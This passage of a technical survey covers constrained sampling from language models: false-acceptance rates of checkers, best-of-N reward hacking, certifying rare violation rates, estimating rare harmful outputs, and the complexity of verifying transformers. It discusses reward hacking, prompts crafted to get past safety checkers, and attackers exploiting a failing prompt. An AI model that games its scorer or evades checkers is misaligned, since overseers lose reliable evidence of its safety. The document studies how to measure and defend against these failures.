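| 0.1 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 9.1% |

When $p = 0.001$, 100,000 draws contain about 100 valid texts and 99,900 invalid ones. A checker with a false-acceptance rate of 1% accepts all 100 valid texts and 999 of the others, so about ten out of eleven accepted texts break the constraint. Reducing that violation rate to 1% would require a false-acceptance rate of about one in 99,000. In general, the false-acceptance rate $f$ can be no higher than roughly $p$ times the violation rate the user wants.

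False rejections do much less harm. They increase the number of draws, and they reduce fidelity if the checker rejects some kinds of valid text more often than others. But if there are no false acceptances, the violation rate stays at zero.

More samples do not help, because every accepted text has the same chance of being wrong, whether it comes from the first draw or the thousandth. The number of draws does not appear in the formula, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also notes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when a system makes $N$ draws, picks one of the accepted texts at random, and gives up if there are none. With $s = p\tau + (1-p)f$ for the chance that one draw passes, the output is valid with probability

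$$\frac{p\tau}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

For $p = 0.001$, $\tau = 1$ and $f = 1\%$, this is 6.1% after 100 draws and 9.1% after 1,000, and it never goes higher. With an exact checker, it would be 9.5% after 100 draws, 63% after 1,000 and nearly 100% after 10,000. With few draws, the faulty checker looks almost as good as an exact one, so a short trial can be misleading.

Across many prompts, extra draws can raise the average violation rate. Suppose half of all prompts have $p = 0.5$ and half have $p = 0.001$, with the same checker. Of the texts that pass on the first draw, 2.9% are invalid. By the tenth draw, nearly all the easy prompts already have a passing text, and 83% of the texts that pass on that draw are invalid. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the system should stop early.

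Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Their checker was HumanEval's original tests, which miss many bugs, and they used a much more thorough set to find out which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single draw from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, even with unlimited draws. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of draws was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero.

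On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that $f$ rises with the model's ability, presumably because better models make mistakes that are harder for the checker to detect. Accepted programs from better models can still be more reliable, because $p$ is also higher for those models.

### Asking again

If a checker's mistakes were independent, repeating the check would greatly reduce the violation rate. Three independent checks, each with a false-acceptance rate of 1%, would all accept the same invalid text only once in a million times. In the example with $p = 0.001$, the violation rate would fall from 91% to 0.1%.

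But checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote can then raise the false-acceptance rate. Suppose one invalid text in twenty is so plausible that a judge accepts it 80% of the time, while judges always reject the other invalid texts and always accept valid ones. A single judge then has a false-acceptance rate of 4%. A majority of three accepts the plausible texts 89.6% of the time, which raises the rate to 4.5%. With $p = 0.1$, the violation rate rises from 26.5% to 28.7%.

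The vote raises the violation rate whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that this happened with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Requiring all the judges to accept a text can't increase false acceptances, but it rejects more of the valid texts and still accepts any text that every judge wrongly accepts every time.

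If a checker gives a score, the user can choose the threshold for accepting a text. The violation rate depends on the checker only through $f/\tau$, the ratio of the false acceptance rate to the true acceptance rate, so a stricter threshold lowers the violation rate if it removes a larger share of the false acceptances than of the true ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the trade-off between these two rates, together with the base model's coverage, determines exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

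### Taking the highest score

Best-of-$N$ uses a score without any threshold:

1. Draw $N$ texts from the base model.
2. Score each one with a learned model of quality.
3. Output the text with the highest score.

This is very strict when $N$ is large, because only the top of the score distribution matters. If the scorer makes its worst mistakes there, drawing more texts turns up more of them. Suppose 1% of texts are valid and score 0.99, one text in 10,000 is invalid but scores 1, and the rest score 0. The scorer's mean squared error is only about 0.0001.

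| Draws $N$ | Chance that the output is valid |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63% |
| 460 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |

At first, more draws make the sample more likely to contain a valid text. After about 460 draws, the growing risk of a glitch outweighs this benefit. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation. Huang and colleagues saw it on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell while the scores kept rising.

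They also asked how well any method could do with such a scorer. In their setting, a method can draw texts, see their scores and see their probabilities under the base model, with no limit on the number of draws. They compare its output with a target distribution, such as the conditional distribution. The coverage here is the average, over texts from the target, of the ratio between the target's probability and the base model's. For the conditional distribution, it is $1/p$. The squared error is the scorer's average over texts from the base model. For any method and any coverage of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a task on which the method falls short of the target's true average quality by at least

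$$\frac14\sqrt{\text{coverage}\times\text{squared error}}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and a squared error of 0.0001, the loss is at least 0.079 on a scale where a valid text counts as 1 and an invalid one as 0. A loss of at most 0.01 would require a squared error of 0.0000016 or less.

This follows because a scorer can be accurate on average but useless on the texts that matter. Suppose two groups of texts each have probability 0.001 under the base model. Only one group is valid, but the scorer gives both a score of 0.5. All other texts are invalid and get 0. The average squared error is only 0.0005, but the scores don't show which group is valid. For at least one of the two possibilities, any method picks the valid group at most half the time, so its loss is at least 0.5. More computation can't help, because neither the samples nor the scores contain the missing information, which an exact checker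 would provide.

Best-of-$N$ does not always reach this limit. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a root-mean-square error of $e$, its loss can be of order $e^{2/3}$ even with the best choice of $N$, while the limit is of order $e$. At $e = 0.01$, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. They propose inference-time pessimism, which makes high-scoring texts more likely but caps the factor by which any text's probability can grow. It weights each text in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, then uses rejection sampling. Its loss matches the limit up to a constant factor, and its guarantee does not weaken as the number of draws increases.

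### The case for best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable answer in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, measured the wrong things for most open-ended tasks. People who train scorers usually have comparisons between pairs of answers, not numerical grades. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by the win rate, which is how often the output beats a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting as half a win. They measure the scorer's error by how often it misjudges such a comparison.

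By these measures, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier bad cases relied on a small group of texts with very high true quality, and missing them hardly affects the win rate. Sriraman and Block also point out that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-$N$ mostly did better than inference-time pessimism or needed fewer samples.

I would not read this as a refutation, and neither do they, since the two papers prove theorems about different goals.

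The disagreement disappears for a hard constraint, where a text is either valid or invalid. The win rate is then $\frac12(1 + v - p)$, where $v$ is the chance that the output is valid, so raising $v$ raises the win rate. Both papers find that best-of-$N$ is close to optimal in this case if $N$ is chosen well. For the conditional distribution, the theory of Huang and colleagues suggests an $N$ of order $\frac1p\ln\frac1e$, which is about 460 in the glitch example.

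It is difficult to know $p$ and $e$ for each prompt, and reward hacking still occurs when $N$ is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore offer a variant that draws $N$ texts and picks one at random from the $N/M$ with the highest scores. In the glitch example with $M = 200$, the top 50 of 10,000 draws contain one glitch on average. The output is valid about 98% of the time, compared with 37% for ordinary best-of-10,000, and drawing more texts does not lower that rate. The user still has to choose $M$, and a 2% violation rate is far from strict validity.

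### Constraints on what a text means

Some constraints have no exact checker. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "done". Given any program, we could write a new one that runs it with its output switched off and then prints "done". The new program prints "done" exactly when the original halts, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program halts, which is undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have.

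This has limited bearing on generated text because a length limit makes the question decidable, as it does for formal proofs. A finite table could hold the correct verdict for every program of up to 1,000 tokens. But the table would be impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would have about $10^{5000}$ rows, and some would be very hard to fill in. For example, a few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and halt on finding one. Determining whether that program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

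A user can often avoid the problem by changing the constraint. If the rule is that a program must print the right answer to a given input within ten seconds, the checker can test this by running the program. It can't test every possible input this way, since a function of two 64-bit numbers has about $10^{38}$ of them.

A checker can instead accept a program only when it can prove that the program is valid. Such a checker has $f = 0$, so the violation rate is zero however rare valid programs are. If $p = 0.1$ and the checker can prove one valid program in five, the system needs 50 draws on average instead of 10. The system also never outputs valid programs that the checker can't prove valid, which reduces fidelity. The model can make checking easier by writing a formal proof along with the program.

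Rules about harm, truth or good taste have no agreed formal definition, so there is no formal statement to prove. People or other language models have to judge whether a text follows them, and because these judges make mistakes, the calculations for faulty checkers apply. A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary prompts may also greatly underestimate the rate on prompts written to get past the checker. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that filters that use much less computation than the model cannot always recognise harmful prompts.

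## Certifying that a generator rarely violates the constraint

When no exact checker can examine every output, some violations may reach users, and the operator has to show that they are rare. The operator usually does this by running the complete system many times, having people or a slow but careful program judge the outputs, and counting the violations.

### Three million clean outputs

Suppose a system has a violation rate of $\varepsilon$. The chance that $N$ independent outputs contain no violation is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run rules out this value of $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence. The largest rate that a clean run leaves open is therefore

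$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Observing 300 outputs without a violation supports an upper limit of 1% on the violation rate, and a limit of one in a million requires 2,995,731 such outputs. A system whose rate is above the limit would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. Conformal calibration needs only about a million examples for an error rate of one in a million, because its guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn.

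A system can meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true violation rate is one in two million, half of what the operator allows, three million outputs contain at least one violation 78% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, the system needs a rate of about one in 28 million. The operator can decide in advance to tolerate one violation, but the test then takes about 4.74 million outputs.

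A cleverer analysis of the outputs cannot much reduce the number needed. Suppose a flawed system behaves exactly like a perfect one, except that each output is invalid with probability $\varepsilon$. A test can tell the two apart only if the flawed system produces a violation among the $N$ outputs tested, which has probability at most $N\varepsilon$. With 100,000 outputs and a violation rate of one in a million, the flawed system produces no violations 90% of the time. A test that always passes the perfect system and rejects the flawed one 95% of the time therefore needs about $3/\varepsilon$ outputs. Allowing the test to reject the perfect system 5% of the time only reduces this from $3.00/\varepsilon$ to $2.94/\varepsilon$. The bound relies on no unproved assumption, but it applies only if the tester sees just the finished outputs.

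At the speed Asadulaev measured for a small model, generating three million outputs of 1,000 tokens one after another would take almost a year, though many machines can share the work. Judging them may be harder. If the judge misses half of all violations, finding none in $N$ outputs supports an upper limit of only $6/N$ on the violation rate. If the judge also wrongly flags one in 10,000 outputs, someone has to review about 300 false alarms. Any change to the weights or the sampling settings requires a new test.

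### Which prompts the certificate covers

The operator also has to choose the distribution of test prompts, and the limit of $3/N$ applies to the average violation rate over that distribution. Suppose the system always fails on a certain kind of prompt, which makes up one in ten million of the test distribution. A test of three million prompts has a 74% chance of including none of this kind. The certificate is then correct, because the average rate is below one in a million. But if such prompts come to make up 1% of real use, at least 1% of outputs will be violations, which is ten thousand times the certified limit.

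If no prompt is more than $R$ times as common in real use as in the test, the violation rate in real use is at most $3R/N$. An attacker who finds a prompt that causes a violation can send it repeatedly, so covering deliberate attacks would require an $R$ too large for the bound to be useful.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a harmful request, even without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also repeatedly tested safety-trained models on the same 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

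*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. It measures how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and extends the curve to the larger number of prompts. The forecasts worked for behaviours that had not appeared in the test, but a different assumption about the shape of the curve led to severe underestimates. The forecasts are useful for planning, but they don't certify that failures will be rare, because nothing guarantees that the curve continues in the same way.

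### Testing a whole distribution

The bound of $1/\varepsilon$ might not apply to a tester who can ask for more than finished outputs. Researchers have studied such testers in distribution testing, where the unknown object is a distribution rather than a single text, as in property testing above. A typical task is to decide whether a distribution equals a known reference or is at least $\delta$ away from it.

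According to *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025), the number of ordinary samples needed is proportional to $\sqrt{K}/\delta^2$, where $K$ is the number of possible texts. The square root comes from the birthday problem. A distribution uniform over an unknown half of the texts looks like one uniform over all of them until samples start to repeat, which takes about $\sqrt{K}$ draws. For strings of 100 bits, that is about $10^{15}$ draws.

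*Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2012) lets the tester choose any set of texts and receive a draw from the distribution restricted to that set. The number of queries grows only as a power of $\log K$, and for some tasks it does not depend on $K$. To detect the secret half, the tester draws a text $x$, picks another text $y$ at random, and asks for ten draws from the set $\{x, y\}$. Under the uniform distribution, both texts almost always appear. Under the other distribution, $y$ has a one-half chance of lying outside the secret half, in which case it never appears. Ten such pairs are nearly always enough, however many texts there are.

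Conditional samples could also certify a tiny violation rate $\varepsilon$. A verifier could choose a valid text $x$ that has probability one in a million, and request draws from the set that contains $x$ and every invalid text. Each draw is invalid with probability $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + 10^{-6})$. If 30 draws all return $x$, then $\varepsilon$ is below one in nine million with 95% confidence. Ordinary sampling would need more than 27 million outputs, all valid, to establish the same limit. However, using only 30 draws assumes an efficient way to condition on a rare event. With rejection sampling, each draw takes about a million outputs when violations are very rare, so the 30 draws take about 30 million.

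A left-to-right model can answer some conditional queries cheaply:

| Condition on the text | Known testing cost | Work for a left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|
| It is in an arbitrary set | Of order $1/\delta^2$ for uniformity or a known reference, up to logarithms | Intractable in the worst case |
| It is one of two given texts | Of order $1/\delta^2$ for uniformity, up to logarithms | Compute two probabilities |
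| Some positions are fixed | Of order $\sqrt n/\delta^2$ for uniformity of $n$ bits; about $n^2$ for any known reference | Intractable in the worst case, if later positions are fixed |
| The first $k$ tokens are fixed | – | Continue from the prefix |
| All positions but one are fixed | – | Compute one probability per possible token |

The first two bounds come from *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017). For fixed positions, *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (Canonne, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves the bound of $\sqrt n/\delta^2$ and shows that it is nearly optimal. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) reports the bound of $n^2$. These bounds greatly reduce the number of samples needed for 100-bit strings, but a language model cannot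 in general produce the conditional samples they require. Sampling the text that comes before a fixed later token is the problem that Pachet and Roy proved hard, since their constraint fixes only where the end marker appears. Sampling is easy when the fixed positions come first, which *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) calls a prefix condition.

Some properties are hard to test even with unrestricted conditional queries. *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (2012) constructs one for which the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of possible outcomes.

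A tester who can compute exact probabilities has a simpler option. If $\pi(x)$ is the model's probability for a text and $Q(x)$ is the reference's, then the total variation distance is the average of

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{Q(x)}{\pi(x)}\right)$$

over texts drawn from the model. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so about 740 samples measure the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the length of the texts. This is a practical way to check fidelity roughly. It does not help with a violation rate of one in a million, because the few texts that make the difference still have to turn up in the sample.

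*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses as its reference a weighted automaton, a finite-state description of a distribution over texts. Its tester sets aside very long texts, which have little total probability, and applies a standard test to the rest. For a regular constraint, one could calculate the automaton's violation rate exactly and use it as an estimate for any model that passes the test. But this estimate is only as precise as the test. With a million possible texts ($K$) and a distance of one in a million ($\delta$), $\sqrt K/\delta^2$ is $10^{15}$ samples, far more than it would take to count violations directly.

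### Why $p$ is harder to estimate than one valid text is to draw

A tester needs the satisfaction probability $p$ to compare a system with the conditional distribution, because that distribution gives a valid text $x$ probability $\pi(x)/p$. For a soft target, the tester instead needs the normalising constant, which makes the reweighted probabilities add up to one. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, determine how many draws from the base model are needed to estimate this constant to within a factor of $1 \pm \eta$.

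The number of draws needed depends on how much of the target's probability lies on texts that are much rarer under the base model than under the target. Let $\mathrm{Cov}(t)$ be the target's total probability on texts whose ratio of target to base probability is at least $t$. Producing one sample within total variation distance $\eta$ of the target takes on the order of $M\log(1/\eta)$ draws, where $M$ is large enough that $\mathrm{Cov}(M)$ is about $\eta$. Estimating the constant takes on the order of $M/\eta$ draws, where $M$ is now large enough that the *average* of $\mathrm{Cov}(t)$ over $t$ from 0 to $M$ is about $\eta$.

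For a hard constraint the ratio is $1/p$ on every valid text, so $\mathrm{Cov}(t)$ is 1 up to $1/p$ and 0 beyond it. The sampler needs $M$ just above $1/p$. For the estimator, the average is $1/(pM)$, which falls to $\eta$ only at $M = 1/(p\eta)$. This gives

$$\text{sampling: } \frac1p\ln\frac1\eta, \qquad\qquad \text{estimating: } \frac{1}{p\,\eta^2}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\eta = 1\%$, the sampler needs about 4,600 draws and the estimator about ten million. The estimator needs more because it must count about 10,000 valid texts to bring the random error in the count down to 1%, while the sampler can stop at its first valid text.

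For soft targets, Block and Shetty bound the number of draws needed in terms of f-divergences, as Block and Polyanskiy did for sampling. If only the KL divergence is known, this number can be exponential in $\mathrm{KL}/\eta$. If the chi-square divergence is known, it is of order $\chi^2/\eta^2$. Stronger assumptions cannot remove the factor of $1/\eta^2$, since estimation takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ draws even when no ratio exceeds 4. In that case, the number of draws the sampler needs grows only with $\log(1/\eta)$.

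This is consistent with the equivalence of approximate counting and approximate sampling for problems that break down into smaller versions of themselves. That result counts two tasks as equivalent if both take polynomial time, and it lets a program also sample from the smaller versions. Block and Shetty allow only whole draws and their weights, and they compare the exact numbers of draws.

Certifying an upper limit on a generator's violation rate takes fewer outputs than measuring the rate. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million outputs, but three million outputs with no violations are enough to show that the rate is at most one in a million.

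### Exact bounds from next-token probabilities

Sampling wastes effort on common outputs, since drawing the same text a thousand times reveals nothing new about it. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, read the model's probabilities and examine each text only once:

1. Start a tree of prefixes with the empty text.
2. Take the most probable item that is still open.
3. If it is an unfinished prefix, run the model once and add every possible next token. If it is a finished text, ask the checker whether it is valid.
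4. Repeat until every open item is below a chosen probability or the budget runs out.

If the valid texts found so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the invalid ones 0.02, then $p$ is between 0.90 and 0.98. The program can stop at any time, and its bounds hold with certainty, not just at some confidence level. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of building the tree reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

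The experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task, and each prompt took about two minutes. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of an acceptable response was certainly below 90%. On toxicity, the method certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. For Gemma-3-12B, the average lower and upper bounds on the chance of a non-toxic response were 3% and 32%, both well below the 90% threshold. For Qwen3-4B, they were 68% and 91%.

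Bounds this wide can prove that a model is unsafe, but they cannot certify a violation rate as low as one in a million. The responses had at most 32 tokens. If each token has two equally likely successors, there are 1,024 texts of ten tokens, and the program can check them all. There are 4.3 billion texts of 32 tokens, and the program would have to check almost all of them to leave only a millionth of the probability unchecked. Drawing three million samples would take less computation.

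Each bound also applies to only one prompt. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random and used an exact version of the calculation behind the $3/N$ rule. They found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their test of privacy leaks were risky for every model. This figure applies only to the distribution they drew the prompts from.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

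Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare violations by sampling from a distribution that makes them more common, then reweighting the samples. Angell and colleagues steer a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. They draw answers from a mixture of the steered and original models, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the mixture. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers one time in a million and the mixture gives them 10% of the time. A thousand answers from the mixture then contain about 100 harmful ones with an average weight of about $10^{-5}$, so the estimated rate is about $100 \times 10^{-5} / 1000 = 10^{-6}$.

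On the models they tested, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But if half of the harmful probability lies in answers that the altered model almost never writes, the estimate will usually be half the true value, with no sign of the error. Finding no harmful answers this way is weaker evidence that they are rare than finding none by ordinary sampling, because the steering may have failed.

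*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point and rewrites the rest, favouring difficult text, then corrects the estimates for this bias. With about 400 million tokens, it could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could with the same number. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, so only their order of magnitude is trustworthy.

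Other methods use the weights more directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random prompt leads a model to write a particular token. The model always writes its most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. They ran 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

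Two of the methods use importance sampling, with gradients guiding the search for prompts that produce the token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's last activations, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 activations into about four billion artificial ones. On transformers with one, two and four layers, the search methods were the most accurate, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token, and ordinary sampling could do no better than that guess with this budget.

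These scores somewhat overstate how accurate the methods are in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without the adjustment, the search methods often return zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into steps and move through the space of activations from each step to the next. For example, they can split a one-in-a-billion event into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. On the same three models, their estimates were less biased but varied more. The recombination method's tendency to overestimate can be an advantage for someone who mainly worries about underestimates.

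*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a calculation from the weights of how the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, the method kept its relative error below 30% for probabilities down to about two in a million, a hundred times lower than sampling could measure. But it was tested on simple networks with random weights, and it has no comparable guarantee for trained ones.

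Wu and Hilton motivate such methods by imagining a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives one particular output is infeasible, but treating the hash as random makes that output's probability easy to estimate. However, an estimate that assumes randomness would miss a secret exception built into the weights. These methods all produce estimates, and none provides an upper limit that holds for every network.

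### Proving that a transformer never fails

A proof about a model's weights could in principle cover every input. The basic problem is to decide whether any text makes a given network output "yes". If we combine a model and a checker into one network that outputs "yes" exactly when the model fails, then proving that no text makes the combined network output "yes" proves that the model never fails.

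Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove that this question is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. EXPSPACE is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question for every transformer, even if P = NP. They study simplified transformers in which each attention step copies information from exactly one position, but the result also holds with the fixed-precision arithmetic that real hardware uses. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) studies the same question for an alternative to transformers and notes similar results for transformer encoders.

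The difficulty comes from very long texts. A transformer whose size is polynomial in $N$ can check that a text counts correctly up to about $2^{2^N}$, so the shortest text it accepts may be that long. For $N = 10$, this is around $10^{308}$ symbols. Limiting the text's length brings the problem down to NP, because running the network is enough to check a proposed text. The problem remains NP-hard, since the weights can encode a logical formula.

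Existing neural network verifiers do not handle language models of practical size. Wadhwa and colleagues explain that these verifiers prove statements about deterministic networks and cannot deal with text sampled token by token. Their method works on models with 70 billion parameters because it treats the network as a source of probabilities and proves nothing about its internals. The method is limited by how long and unpredictable the output is.

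### Proving the rule instead

With token blocking, the proof of validity doesn't depend on the model's weights. It requires only that the prefix checker and the procedure for applying it are correct, so it covers every prompt, including those an attacker writes, and still holds after retraining. The same is true of rejection sampling with an outcome checker that has been proved correct. For a phone number format, a program can go through all the prefix checker's states in well under a second. Three million sampled outputs with no violations would give a weaker guarantee, and only for the distribution of prompts used in the test.

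The proof depends on the rule that the software actually enforces. The engines that Geng and colleagues tested sometimes enforced a looser rule than the schema, and a test on ordinary requests could easily miss the difference. An operator who can validate finished documents exactly should do so, because a second check takes little time and catches mistakes in the blocking code. A constraint such as harmlessness has no agreed rule to prove, so the operator has to rely on people or models to judge sampled outputs.
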